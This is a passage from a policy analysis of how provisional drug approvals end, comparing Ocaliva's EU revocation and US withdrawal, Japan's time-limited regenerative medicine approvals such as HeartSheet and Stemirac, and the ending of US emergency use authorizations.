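The companies' main positive evidence came from comparing people on Ocaliva with people who had never taken it. Researchers had already compared patients who stayed on the drug after its first trial with patients in two disease registries. In both comparisons, patients on Ocaliva had about a 70% lower risk of a transplant or death.

Intercept planned a similar comparison for COBALT before the trial began, which counts in the comparison's favour. The researchers searched an American database of insurance claims covering about 330 million people and found 109,970 with codes for the disease. Only 7,693 had a year of complete blood tests, and 1,233 met entry criteria like COBALT's. After weighting the outside patients to resemble those in the trial, they counted bad outcomes in 10.1% of COBALT's Ocaliva group and 21.5% of the outside group,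 a risk reduction of about 61%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the randomized one. COBALT's placebo patients did as well as those on Ocaliva, so they would presumably also have done better than the outside patients. Some of the placebo patients had switched to Ocaliva, but the more likely explanation is that people who join trials differ from people in insurance records, or get closer care.

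The counting rules may also have favoured Ocaliva. The database lacked the blood tests for one of COBALT's outcomes, a score of how badly the liver is failing, so the comparison left it out. The researchers also stopped counting a patient's outcomes 90 days after she stopped taking Ocaliva. Someone whose liver is getting worse may well stop the drug months before she needs a transplant, and her transplant would then be left out, while an outside patient's would be counted because she had no drug to stop. These rules probably help explain why 10.1% of the Ocaliva group had bad outcomes in this comparison, against 28.6% in the main analysis.

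Neither regulator accepted the comparison as proof. EMA's committee considered such studies exploratory and not credible enough to outweigh a randomized, placebo-controlled trial. FDA concluded that the study did not meet its standard for an adequate and well-controlled investigation, according to Pink Sheet's *Ocaliva Confirmatory Trial Failed To Verify Benefit In Primary Biliary Cholangitis*.

### Six renewals and a revocation

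EMA's *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation* lists every change to Ocaliva's European authorization. The Commission renewed the authorization six times between December 2018 and November 2023. In recommending each of the last five renewals, EMA's committee wrote that the drug's quality, safety and efficacy "continue to be adequately and sufficiently demonstrated". It wrote this in September 2022, nine months after COBALT had stopped early, and again on 14 September 2023.

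Four weeks later, on 12 October 2023, the Commission asked EMA to reconsider the whole authorization, because COBALT suggested the drug might not work and its safety was a concern. The committee concluded that month that the trial hadn't shown a benefit across the range of patients. On 15 November the Commission renewed the authorization anyway.

COBALT's report wasn't due until December 2023, a date EMA had agreed to at the 2020 renewal, so the November renewal probably just kept the drug's legal status unchanged while the review ran. Still, doctors can't judge whether the drug works from a renewal that regulators grant after the trial has failed.

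The review took ten and a half months. The committee consulted liver specialists and patients and recommended revocation on 27 June 2024 (EMA's list of procedures dates the opinion 29 July). The Commission revoked the authorization on 30 August. Safety was part of the Commission's original request, and the committee found that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks, although ConsultantLive repeats Advanz's claim that the decision wasn't based on any safety concerns.

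### Twelve weeks under a court order

Advanz sued the Commission on 3 September 2024. The next day, the President of the EU's General Court suspended the revocation, so Ocaliva was legally on sale again. BioWorld reported that 7,000 existing patients would keep access and that new patients could start the drug too. EMA's committee had advised against starting new patients outside a clinical trial.

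To win a suspension, Advanz had to show that the revocation risked causing serious and irreparable harm, according to lawyers at Van Bael & Bellis quoted in Pink Sheet's *Ocaliva*. The court published little about its reasons. The President made the order within a day, so he can't have weighed the evidence in much depth, and he probably wanted to keep things as they were until he had heard both sides.

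He cancelled the suspension on 26 November, and the revocation took effect again. ADVANZ PHARMA (2024) said that the order considered only the harm to the company, not the effect on patients or whether the Commission was right. If so, neither the claim that patients needed Ocaliva nor the evidence that it didn't work affected the decision. Advanz may have lost because money can usually compensate for lost sales.

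The suspension lasted 83 days but could have lasted much longer. Advanz was also asking the court to annul the revocation and expected a ruling in 2025. Van Bael & Bellis (2024) initially described the suspension as lasting through both the interim proceedings and that case. If it had, doctors could have kept prescribing the drug for perhaps another year, even though EMA's committee had found that its benefits didn't outweigh its risks.

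The EU's Official Journal summarizes Advanz's arguments in *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 3 września 2024 r* (2024), the Polish version of its notice of the case:

- The revocation cut off an annual renewal that was still under way, and so denied the company an effective remedy.
- The outside experts were biased, had conflicts of interest and had too little time to prepare.
- The Commission claimed that the drug didn't work without examining whether it could.
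- It relied on one inconclusive analysis of one trial and set aside all the favourable evidence.
- It revoked the authorization at once, without considering the new studies that Advanz had proposed.

The last argument resembles the one Genentech and Covis made to FDA, that a drug should stay on sale while its maker looks for better evidence. The complaint about the experts is different, because a court could find the procedure unfair even if the scientific conclusion was correct.

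ALTIUS's *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* describes the annulment case as ongoing. The court let a patient association intervene in the case to support one side, but in another case it refused to let an association bring its own challenge. In practice, it is therefore mostly the company that decides whether to go to court.

EMA said that even without the EU authorization, Advanz could supply people already on Ocaliva through compassionate use or named-patient programmes, where national rules allow them. *Optimizing Care in Primary Biliary Cholangitis* reports that the British regulator, which is outside the EU system, has kept its own approval.

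### The American path

In May 2021, FDA warned against using Ocaliva in patients with the most advanced cirrhosis. The EU adopted a similar warning 13 months later, in June 2022, even though European regulators had renewed the drug's authorization in the meantime. By the time the EU acted, EMA had 186 reports of liver problems from ordinary use, about a dozen of them in patients who seemed not to have cirrhosis.

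In September 2024 FDA said that COBALT had failed to verify a benefit. Intercept replied that Ocaliva should remain available, as other drugs had after failing their confirmatory trials. Covis had made a similar argument for Makena. BioSpace's *Intercept Withdraws Embattled Liver Drug from US Market* reports that FDA's advisers didn't find a favourable balance of benefits and risks, and that later that year the agency refused to convert the approval to an ordinary one. The accelerated approval stayed in force, so Intercept could keep selling the drug.

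In 2024 FDA warned of serious liver injury in patients without cirrhosis, who could still take the drug after the 2021 restriction. Trial data collected after approval had also shown more transplants and deaths on Ocaliva than on placebo, according to Epocrates. FDA advised frequent liver tests but said it wasn't clear that they would be enough to prevent the injuries, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The company-funded paper by Kowdley and colleagues had given a very different view of the drug's risks, reporting no new safety signals in COBALT.

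Ocaliva stayed on sale for months after the warning, which was FDA's fourth safety alert about the drug since 2016 (Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Ocaliva Blow Spells Changes In Primary Biliary Cholangitis Landscape*). In 2025 the agency put the drug's American trials on hold and asked Intercept to withdraw it. Intercept announced on 11 September that it would comply, though it still disagreed with FDA about the benefits and risks (Fierce Pharma's *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US*). FDA therefore didn't have to use the faster withdrawal procedure that Congress created in 2022.

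By then, according to MedCity News, FDA had approved newer drugs from Ipsen and Gilead that lacked Ocaliva's safety risks. These alternatives made Ocaliva easier to give up for patients and probably for Intercept, which would have been defending an old drug against better ones.

### The two timelines

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early approval | December 2016 | 2016 |
| COBALT stops | December 2021 | December 2021 |
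| Regulator questions or rejects the trial's evidence | October 2023 | September 2024 |
| Formal decision on the evidence | Revocation, 30 August 2024 | Refusal to convert, 2024 |
| End | 26 November 2024, after the suspension | Company announces withdrawal, 11 September 2025 |
| Time from COBALT stopping to the end | 35 months | 45 months |

Europe was ten months faster, mainly because it started earlier. Both systems left a long gap after COBALT stopped: 22 months before the Commission opened its review, and 33 months before FDA said publicly that the trial had failed. The Commission then took just over 13 months to finally end the authorization, including the court's twelve weeks. About 12 months passed between FDA's statement and Intercept's announcement. The starting points aren't quite equivalent, since FDA must have been studying the evidence before it spoke, but there is no sign that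 the European procedure moved faster once it had begun.

### What the annual renewal added

The Commission ended Ocaliva's authorization through a review procedure separate from the annual renewal. It can use this procedure for any drug with an EU-wide authorization, including an ordinary one with no end date. The condition that Ocaliva's maker run COBALT mattered much more than the renewal because it produced the evidence, and FDA had imposed the same condition. Advanz even based one of its court arguments on the renewal, claiming that the Commission had interrupted a process the company was entitled to finish.

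Annual renewal would, however, have limited the delay if the Commission had done nothing. The committee had given its last two renewal opinions in September, so the next would have been due around September 2024, when it would have had COBALT's full report. If the committee had refused renewal then and a re-examination had taken as long as Blenrep's, it would have confirmed the refusal that December. The Commission would still have had to decide, so the authorization would probably have ended in early 2025, a few months later than it did. FDA had no comparable renewal deadline to force it to act, even after it refused to convert the approval.

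## Japan and Australia: approvals with a fixed end date

European regulators could have kept renewing Ocaliva's authorization every year indefinitely, whereas Japan and Australia set a date by which a company must prove that its drug works or lose the approval. Since November 2014, Japan has let companies sell cell and gene therapies on early evidence for a fixed term, and it has approved eight products this way. Three have reached the end of their terms. Regulators refused full approval for one, the maker of another withdrew its application, and an expert panel backed full approval of the third in October 2026.

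### How the Japanese scheme works

The scheme applies only to regenerative medicine products, which under Japanese law are gene therapies and products made from human cells. The health ministry's outline of the scheme, *再生医療等製品の条件及び期限付き承認制度* (2024), explains that cells vary from person to person, so products made from them vary too, and a company would need a long time to collect enough data to prove that one works. The ministry therefore accepts a trial that allows it to presume a benefit, and it checks for short-term harm. Doctors must explain the risks to patients and get their consent.

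The approval lasts at most seven years and comes with conditions, usually a study of every patient who gets the product. Before it expires, the company must file a new application with the data it has collected. Reviewers at the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) assess the application, an expert panel advises, and the ministry either grants an ordinary approval or lets the conditional one end. Under ministry guidance, the approval cannot continue if the data don't confirm that the product works.

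Because the company bears the burden of proof, an inconclusive result is enough to end a Japanese approval.

### HeartSheet: eight years and a refusal

Terumo developed HeartSheet with Osaka University for people with severe heart failure caused by blocked arteries. Surgeons take muscle from the patient's thigh, a laboratory grows the cells, and surgeons then open the chest and lay five sheets of them on the heart.

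The ministry approved HeartSheet in September 2015 on the basis of a trial of seven patients with no comparison group. After 26 weeks, ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was unchanged in five patients and worse in two. Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* that the trial had no planned main measure of benefit, and that of the first four products, only HeartSheet was approved without any reported improvement.

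Terumo had five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 similar untreated patients. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. Signing contracts with hospitals had taken longer than expected, so in January 2019 the ministry extended the term by three years. This brought the total to eight years, one more than the law allows for an initial term.

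Terumo filed its application on 7 September 2023, in the last month of the extended term. According to PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024), surgeons had taken muscle from 60 patients, but 49 received the sheets, mostly because cells from nine of the other 11 didn't meet the manufacturing standard. The comparison group had 102 patients.

Before adjustment, 20% of the patients treated with HeartSheet had died, against 28% of the others, but the treated patients were on average ten years younger. PMDA accepted a method that gives more weight to patients who resemble those in the other group, and with this weighting the figures were 26% with HeartSheet and 22% without it. On the main measure, the time until a patient died of heart disease, the hazard ratio was 1.9, meaning that such deaths occurred at almost twice the rate with HeartSheet. The plausible range was 0.8 to 4.4, so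 a small benefit and a large harm were both still possible.

Terumo had planned the study to detect a fall in two-year heart deaths from 25% to 5%. That was an extraordinarily large effect to expect, since no patient's heart had pumped better in the earlier trial, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

Terumo argued that the evidence as a whole still favoured HeartSheet. Over a year, the share of patients with serious symptoms fell from 98% to 26% in the HeartSheet group and from 93% to 65% in the comparison group. PMDA replied that the doctors judging these symptoms knew who had had the operation. When an outside laboratory measured the patients' hearts from scans, 8% of the HeartSheet group had improved by at least five points after six months, against 17% of the comparison group. Terumo also relied on a group of healthier patients who seemed to live longer with the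 sheets, but the data needed to identify such patients were missing for more than a quarter of the HeartSheet group and 44% of the comparison group.

The expert panel rejected HeartSheet on 19 July 2024, and Terumo stopped selling it the next day. The panel also concluded that presuming a benefit in 2015 had been "not inappropriate", which is hard to accept because none of the seven patients had improved.

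Pharma Japan's *HeartSheet’s Conditional Approval to Be Withdrawn as Early as August* (2024) reported a week later that the ministry would withdraw the approval. The approval had lasted about ten months past its eight-year term because Terumo had applied in time. A European authorization also stays valid during a dispute over its renewal, but Terumo's Japanese approval ended after a single review.

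### Collategene: the company withdrew its application

Collategene, from the small company AnGes, is an injection of DNA that makes cells produce a growth factor. Japan's health ministry approved it in March 2019, for five years, to treat ulcers caused by blocked arteries.

Collategene had better evidence than HeartSheet, including a randomized trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Ulcers improved in all 11 patients on Collategene and in two of five on placebo. If the drug did nothing, chance would put all three patients whose ulcers didn't improve in the placebo group about once in 56 trials. Among patients with pain but no ulcers, 8 of 16 improved on the drug and 2 of 8 on placebo.

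The study of patients treated after approval didn't reproduce these results. AnGes had applied for full approval in 2023, but Citeline's *AnGes To Withdraw, Refile HGF Gene Therapy In Japan* reports that the company decided to withdraw the application and file a new one later. AnGes stopped sales, and the conditional approval ended on 27 June 2024, five years and three months after it began. PMDA lists the authorization as expired.

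This is the closest Japanese example of an approval lapsing. AnGes still had to decide to withdraw its application, and the approval would probably have lasted a few months longer if the company had waited for a decision. But nobody had to hold a hearing or prove that the drug didn't work. AnGes could also reapply with better evidence, as GSK did with Blenrep in Europe.

### Stemirac: the first to win over the panel

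Nipro developed Stemirac with Sapporo Medical University for people with recent spinal cord injuries. Doctors take bone marrow from the patient, usually within 31 days of the injury. Stem cells from the marrow are multiplied in a laboratory and later returned to the patient through a drip.

Japan's health ministry approved a stem cell therapy for spinal cord injury in December 2018 for seven years. In a trial at one hospital, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a standard disability scale about seven months after their injury. The trial had no comparison group, a serious weakness because some people regain movement after a spinal injury without special treatment. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial New Stem Cell Therapy Targets Spinal-Cord Injuries* (2019) reported on the dispute over the therapy's launch.

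Both parts of the comparison that Nipro had to make covered patients aged 20 to 70, according to the Japanese news report *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026).

| Patients | Given Stemirac | Outside comparison group | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck injury, most severe grade | 27 | 54 | Share improving by two grades or more |
| Next two grades | 63 | 125 | Share improving by one grade or more |

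Nipro applied for full approval on 14 November 2025, six weeks before the term ended, and the expert panel backed it on 15 October 2026. The next day, with formal approval still pending, the health minister said no product had moved from time-limited to full approval before. He called Stemirac groundbreaking and mentioned patients who had walked again after treatment and rehabilitation.

The panel met in private, and three days later neither Nipro nor the ministry had published the results of the comparison. Without them, nobody outside the process could yet judge whether the panel was right, because when patients walk again after both treatment and rehabilitation, their recovery doesn't show which of the two helped. Such a comparison can produce an unfavourable result, as a similar one did for HeartSheet. But neither product was tested in a randomized trial, so the comparison has the same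 weakness as Ocaliva's comparison with patients outside its trial.

### The products with time left

Five other products still have conditional approval, and the first of their terms ends in 2028.

| Product | Use | Conditional approval |
|---|---|---|
| Delytact | Malignant glioma, a brain cancer | June 2021 |
| Akuugo | Traumatic brain injury | July 2024 |
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | May 2025 |
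| RiHEART | Severe heart failure | March 2026 |
| Amchepry | Parkinson's disease | March 2026 |

The main evidence for Delytact, a modified herpes virus, was a trial at a single hospital, where 12 of the first 13 patients were alive after a year. The researchers stopped the trial early because the results looked good, as happened in Makena's first trial.

Part of an approval's term can pass before patients get the product, as with Akuugo. Its maker, SanBio, first had to obtain permission to ship it, and in March 2026 Pharma Japan reported that the company aimed to ship it after an insurance listing that May. By then, nearly two years of the term had passed without sales, and so without data from new patients.

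Japan approved Elevidys almost a year after FDA had converted its accelerated approval to a full one for patients who can walk. Japan therefore still requires evidence that FDA no longer makes a condition of approval for those patients.

RiHEART and Amchepry are the first treatments made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary cells that scientists have reset so they can turn into other types. RiHEART consists of sheets of heart muscle, which Osaka University tested in trials. The Japan News' *iPS Cell Products for Parkinson’s, Heart Disease OK’d for Commercialization* (2026) reports that exercise capacity improved in four of eight patients. Amchepry consists of nerve cells that surgeons implant in the brain. The cells produced dopamine, the chemical that people with Parkinson's lack, in all six patients assessed, and symptoms improved in four of them.

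Chuikyo (2026), the council that advises on health insurance prices, explains why this was enough for RiHEART. The ministry's guidance lets reviewers presume that a product works if it shows a meaningful effect in some patients with a progressive, irreversible disease that existing drugs can no longer help. HeartSheet had no reported improvement, so it might not have met that standard.

RiHEART's follow-up study, however, looks easier to pass than HeartSheet's. Terumo had to show that HeartSheet patients lived longer, while RiHEART's maker, Cuorips, will measure how many of 75 patients improve their exercise capacity within a year without their hearts becoming more enlarged. These changes can be measured sooner than survival and may matter to patients. But unless Cuorips compares the 75 with similar untreated patients, it will be hard to tell how many would have done as well without treatment.

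Amchepry may run short of time before its seven-year approval ends. According to NDTV's *First Patient Undergoes Pioneering Stem-Cell Treatment For Parkinson's*, surgeons performed the first transplant since the approval in October 2026, and Sumitomo Pharma plans 20 to 30 by March 2029, three years into the approval. Recruitment for HeartSheet was also slow, and the ministry gave Terumo three more years.

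### Who pays before there is proof

In an ordinary trial, the company usually pays for the experimental treatment. Under the Japanese scheme, national health insurance pays most of the bill and patients pay part of it, while the company collects the data it needs. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* describes this as patients subsidizing the product's development.

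HeartSheet cost 14.76 million yen per patient, about $99,000, so the 49 transplants in the study would have cost more than 700 million yen at that price. Stemirac cost slightly more. In 2019 Nipro forecast that Stemirac's sales would peak at 3.7 billion yen in the ninth year, two years after the approval was due to end. The company evidently expected to keep selling the product, although the ministry had only presumed that it worked.

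Supporters reply that patients with no other option would rather have an uncertain treatment now than a proven one in ten years. They add that the patients consented and that many might never have got into a trial. Hakariya and colleagues criticize the initial approval of HeartSheet but accept that the scheme functioned appropriately, because regulators refused full approval when the evidence fell short.

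The refusal spared future patients but did nothing for those who had already had chest surgery and paid their share of the cost. It would be fairer to make the company bear more of the cost until it has proof. Japan has moved a little in this direction. According to later coverage listed in Pharma Japan's *AnGes Alters Strategy for Collategene, Halts Japan Sales for Fresh Submission*, Chuikyo urged a rethink of insurance coverage in August 2024 and backed halving the profit allowance in the prices of these products in November 2025. New pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with Elevidys.

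Hakariya and colleagues also want companies to start confirmatory trials before approval. The HeartSheet case supports this, since Terumo began its study of treated patients eight months after approval and took years to complete enrollment.

### Australia's limit and Canada's lack of one

Australia has offered provisional registration since 2018 for medicines of all kinds that treat serious conditions. The first term is two years, and a company can ask for up to two extensions of up to two years each. The provisional registration lapses if the medicine hasn't obtained full registration by the six-year limit.

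Australia's system combines regular review, as in Europe, with a final date, as in Japan. Under Australia's limit, Translarna's European authorization would have ended in 2020, two years before its second trial failed, and Ocaliva's would have ended in late 2022, two years before it actually did. The limit could also remove a useful medicine because its trial was slow.

The Australian rules don't show how often regulators have converted registrations, extended them or let them lapse. No medicine could have reached the six-year limit before 2024, so there must be little experience of it. The conclusion below is based only on Japan.

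Canada's conditional approvals, unlike those in Japan and Australia, never expire automatically. McPhail, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Canada’s notice of compliance with conditions policy*, studied 148 drugs that Health Canada authorized under its conditional approval policy between 1998 and 2021, most of them on the basis of a single trial with no comparison group. The policy is set out in a guidance document without the force of law, and the authorization is legally the same as an ordinary one. A company that can't meet its deadline can propose a new one. Health Canada has to act to end an authorization, and it has rarely done so for failure to confirm a drug's benefit. McPhail and colleagues recommend automatic expiry.

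### Whether the end date produced decisions

In Japan, Terumo, AnGes and Nipro, the three companies whose end dates have come due, each had to file an application. None could keep selling its product while leaving a failed or unfinished study unresolved, as companies have done in the United States. Regulators also reviewed the evidence quickly. PMDA and its advisers took ten and a half months to reject Terumo's HeartSheet, less time than FDA needed just to open its case against Pepaxto.

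The process was slow even with an end date. HeartSheet was on sale for almost nine years, and the panel supported Stemirac only after nearly eight. Two of the three companies applied in the last weeks of their terms, which suggests that a long term may encourage a long study. The ministry postponed HeartSheet's end date when recruitment fell behind, and it could do the same for other products.

With only three cases, all three could have ended in a decision by chance. That would happen about one time in five even if an end date produced a decision only six times in ten. The cases were also fairly easy, since HeartSheet had few patients and AnGes withdrew its own application. Nobody yet knows whether Japan would remove a popular product or accept weak evidence for it. Elevidys could be a harder test, because families of boys with Duchenne have already persuaded one regulator to keep drugs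 that failed their trials.

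## Emergency use authorizations: permission tied to a declared emergency

Japan's fixed terms require a company to ask for a decision by a known date, but an American emergency use authorization (EUA) has no set end. It lasts until FDA revokes it or the US health secretary ends the emergency declaration that permits it. Officials have revoked authorizations much faster than they have ended declarations. In 2020 FDA revoked its authorization of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 after 79 days. The declarations for COVID-19 products were still in force more than three years after the public health emergency ended, and tests for Ebola and Zika remain authorized under declarations from 2014 and 2016.

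### How section 564 works

Congress created the power to grant emergency use authorizations in 2004, in section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The US health department's notice *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (HHS, 2026) sets out the steps.

1. A cabinet secretary makes a determination. The health secretary can determine that there is a public health emergency, or a significant potential for one. The defense and homeland security secretaries can do the same for military emergencies and attacks at home, and the homeland security secretary can also identify a "material threat".
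2. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of some type of product, such as tests for the Zika virus.
3. FDA can authorize individual products under that declaration.

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* gives the criteria for the third step. The threat must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. Based on all the available scientific evidence, it must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". According to PQRI (2021), a training presentation on the process, FDA can still decline to authorize a product that meets every criterion.

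The "may be effective" standard is lower than even that of accelerated approval, which requires substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate. An EUA can rest on laboratory work and a few case reports if nothing better exists, which allows FDA to act quickly. *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* (Ghadanian and Schafheutle, 2023) found that FDA took a median of 36 days to grant an EUA for a COVID-19 medicine, while the EU's conditional authorizations took 24. Only four of the American trials were complete at authorization.

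An authorization can end in three ways. FDA can revoke it if the circumstances that justified it no longer exist, the product no longer meets the criteria, or public health or safety requires it. The health secretary can end the declaration, which ends every authorization under it on the same day. The product can also receive ordinary approval, which makes the authorization unnecessary.

FDA doesn't have to hold a hearing or consult advisers before it revokes an EUA. The law also leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, so a company has little to argue in court. Genentech couldn't have kept Avastin's indication for months under these rules.

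### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for people in hospital with COVID-19 who couldn't join a trial. Laboratory experiments suggested that the drugs blocked the virus, and doctors had reported good results in small groups of patients. Nobody had yet run a randomized trial large enough to show whether they saved lives.

The British RECOVERY trial did so in under ten weeks. It randomly assigned hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or to usual care alone, and on 5 June the researchers announced that the drug didn't reduce deaths. In the final figures, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, against 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. The results were consistent with anything from a 3% lower death rate to a 23% higher one, which ruled out a large benefit.

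FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, ten days after the announcement. It concluded that the authorized doses were unlikely to stop the virus and that the possible benefits no longer outweighed the risks, which included dangerous heart rhythms. For Avastin and Pepaxto, FDA took more than a year after the trial results even to propose withdrawal.

The looser legal procedure explains only part of this difference. COVID-19 kills within weeks and hospitals were full of patients, so a trial could reach a clear answer within a few months. The RECOVERY trial took place in Britain, where the American authorization couldn't draw patients away from it. No company had sales to defend, because the authorization covered drugs that manufacturers had donated to the federal stockpile. The government agency that had requested the authorization also asked FDA to revoke it.

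Hydroxychloroquine stayed on the market after the revocation because its approval for established uses remained, as Azizi Search's *Emergency use authorization* notes. Doctors could still prescribe it off-label for COVID-19.

### Antibodies and plasma

Eli Lilly's bamlanivimab is a laboratory-made antibody that attaches to one spot on the coronavirus's outer protein and blocks the virus from entering cells. If a mutation changes that spot, the antibody no longer attaches. The FDA authorized bamlanivimab in November 2020. On 16 April 2021, as resistant variants spread, the agency revoked the authorization for bamlanivimab used alone. Lilly's combination of two antibodies remained available.

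That combination also did not work against the Omicron variant, nor did a rival treatment from Regeneron. In January 2022 FDA limited both to patients likely to have caught a variant the antibodies could still block. Omicron had almost completely replaced those variants in the United States, so FDA had in effect stopped both treatments without revoking their authorizations.

For these decisions, FDA relied mainly on laboratory tests of whether an antibody still neutralized the virus, without waiting for a trial in which patients did badly. This was sensible because a trial would have taken longer than the variant lasted. It was also unusual, because regulators that allowed a drug onto the market based on a laboratory or scan measurement have generally wanted a failed trial or clear harm before withdrawing it.

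FDA was less firm with plasma from recovered patients, which it authorized in August 2020. In January 2021 RECOVERY's preliminary results showed that 18% of patients died within 28 days whether or not they received the plasma. The next month FDA kept the authorization but limited it to plasma with high levels of antibodies, given early in the illness. Its reason was that RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital, and antibodies should work best before a person is very sick. Genentech and Makena's owner gave the same kind of reason when their trials failed.

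### Vaccines and the move to ordinary approval

NewsNation reports that Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine moved from an EUA to full approval in 2021 and Moderna's in 2022. The approvals at first covered only older teenagers and adults, so the EUAs continued for children while the companies collected more data.

Several drugs followed the same path. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* archive, the antiviral remdesivir won approval for most hospital patients while its EUA, granted in May 2020, continued for small children. Approval now covers certain infants and children too. FDA revoked the COVID-19 authorization of the arthritis drug Actemra on 8 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Finally Catches Up on COVID Drug Revocation*, and the drug is now approved for certain adults and children with COVID-19. Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill, is approved for certain adults but still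 under an EUA for adolescents.

FDA revoked the vaccine EUAs on 27 August 2025, the day it approved updated vaccines from Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax for people over 65 and younger people with a condition that raises their risk. *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the revocation. The formal notice is FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025).

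The announcement combined two changes. Pfizer's ordinary approval had covered everyone aged 12 and over, and its EUA had covered younger children. FDA narrowed the approval, which left healthy adults under 65 outside the label. The EUA revocation mostly affected young children, and FDA no longer permitted Pfizer's vaccine for those under five.

No failed trial preceded these revocations. The stated reason, that approved products had replaced the emergency ones, fits the legal criteria, but Kennedy had also petitioned FDA in 2021 to rescind the vaccine authorizations. The discretion that let FDA drop hydroxychloroquine in ten days also lets it revoke any other emergency authorization just as easily, even if the evidence has not changed.

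### Why the end of the emergency changed nothing

The COVID-19 public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but the EUAs stayed in force because they were based on a different law, as FDA's *FAQs* explain.

| | Public health emergency | EUA declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 319, Public Health Service Act | Section 564, Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| What it allows | Grants, contracts and investigations | Emergency authorization of products |
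| Duration | 90 days, unless the secretary extends it | Until the secretary ends it |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 to May 2023 | From February and March 2020, four declarations |

The COVID-19 public health emergency would lapse unless the health secretary extended it, as secretaries had done every three months for more than three years. The EUA declarations would continue until the department decided to end them, and it chose to keep them. On 15 March 2023, eight weeks before the emergency ended, the secretary amended the original 2020 determination, which had found a public health emergency. The Federal Register's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023) records the new wording, which covers an emergency "or a significant potential" for one. The declarations could then stand even if nobody thought the emergency was still going on.

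The declarations stood for another three years. On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that the circumstances no longer justified them. According to Rural Health Information Hub (2026), the three declarations for tests, respirators and other devices end on 26 December 2026, and the one for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027. The drug declaration will by then have lasted more than seven years. FDA warns on its *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page that the remaining drug authorizations will end that day.

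According to MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations*, the department decided to end the authorizations because approved products were widely available, people relied less on the emergency ones, and manufacturers had had years to prepare. Most of this had been true for some time. Kennedy said the decision would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted".

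### Tests and devices

Tests, protective equipment and other devices make up most of the authorizations. The law firm MoFo's *Because No One is Immune to the Law* counted more than 600 COVID-19 EUAs when only three were for vaccines and ten for treatments. FDA had authorized only a few dozen products in all earlier emergencies combined.

FDA ended some of these quickly too. It revoked the authorization of one antibody test in June 2020, two months after granting it, because the test wasn't accurate enough. In 2021, when approved respirators were plentiful again, it revoked the authorizations of imported substitutes and of machines for decontaminating used masks. Other authorizations ended at a company's request. PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Plug on Emergency Blood Filter* (2026) reports that ExThera Medical gave up the EUA for its Seraph 100 blood filter in November 2025.

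For everything else, FDA's March 2023 *Transition Plan for Medical Devices Issued Emergency Use Authorizations* applies. In it, FDA asks makers that want to stay on the market to apply for ordinary clearance before the declarations end. If FDA has accepted an application for review by then, it generally won't object to continued sales while it decides. The end on 26 December will therefore be less abrupt than it appears.

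The end date seems to be changing what companies do. SEKISUI Diagnostics (2026) launched a cleared combined test for COVID-19 and flu in October and said it would move existing customers to it before the termination took effect. The source is the company's own advertising, but makers had known since 2023 that the authorizations would eventually end, and a fixed date gave them a reason to act by then.

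Drug makers have until June 2027. Even if Pfizer doesn't win approval for adolescents in time, those who need Paxlovid probably won't lose it completely, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug off-label. They can't do that with a product that has no approval at all, although section 564 lets a patient who has already started one continue if the doctor finds it necessary.

### The declarations still in force

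Some emergency declarations predate those for COVID-19. The table combines the list in FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* as of late July 2026 with the declaration the health secretary issued in August.

| Emergency | Declared | Full years by December 2026 | Current authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H7N9 bird flu | April 2013 | 13 | 3 tests |
| MERS, a coronavirus disease | May 2013 | 13 | 2 tests |
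| Ebola | August 2014 | 12 | 8 tests |
| Zika | February 2016 | 10 | 14 tests |
| Nerve agents and some insecticides | April 2017 | 9 | 1 antidote injector |
| Severe bleeding in combat | July 2018 | 8 | 2 freeze-dried plasma products |
| COVID-19 (four declarations) | February–March 2020 | 6 | Drugs, tests and other devices |
| Mpox (two declarations) | August–September 2022 | 4 | 1 vaccine, plus tests |
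| New World screwworm, a livestock parasite | August 2025 | 1 | Animal drugs only |
| Pain in combat casualties | August 2026 | 0 | Military pain drugs, once FDA authorizes them |

That makes at least 14 declarations, or 11 once the three for COVID-19 devices end. There may be others that no longer have any authorized products. The six that predate COVID-19 support 30 authorizations, 27 of them for tests.

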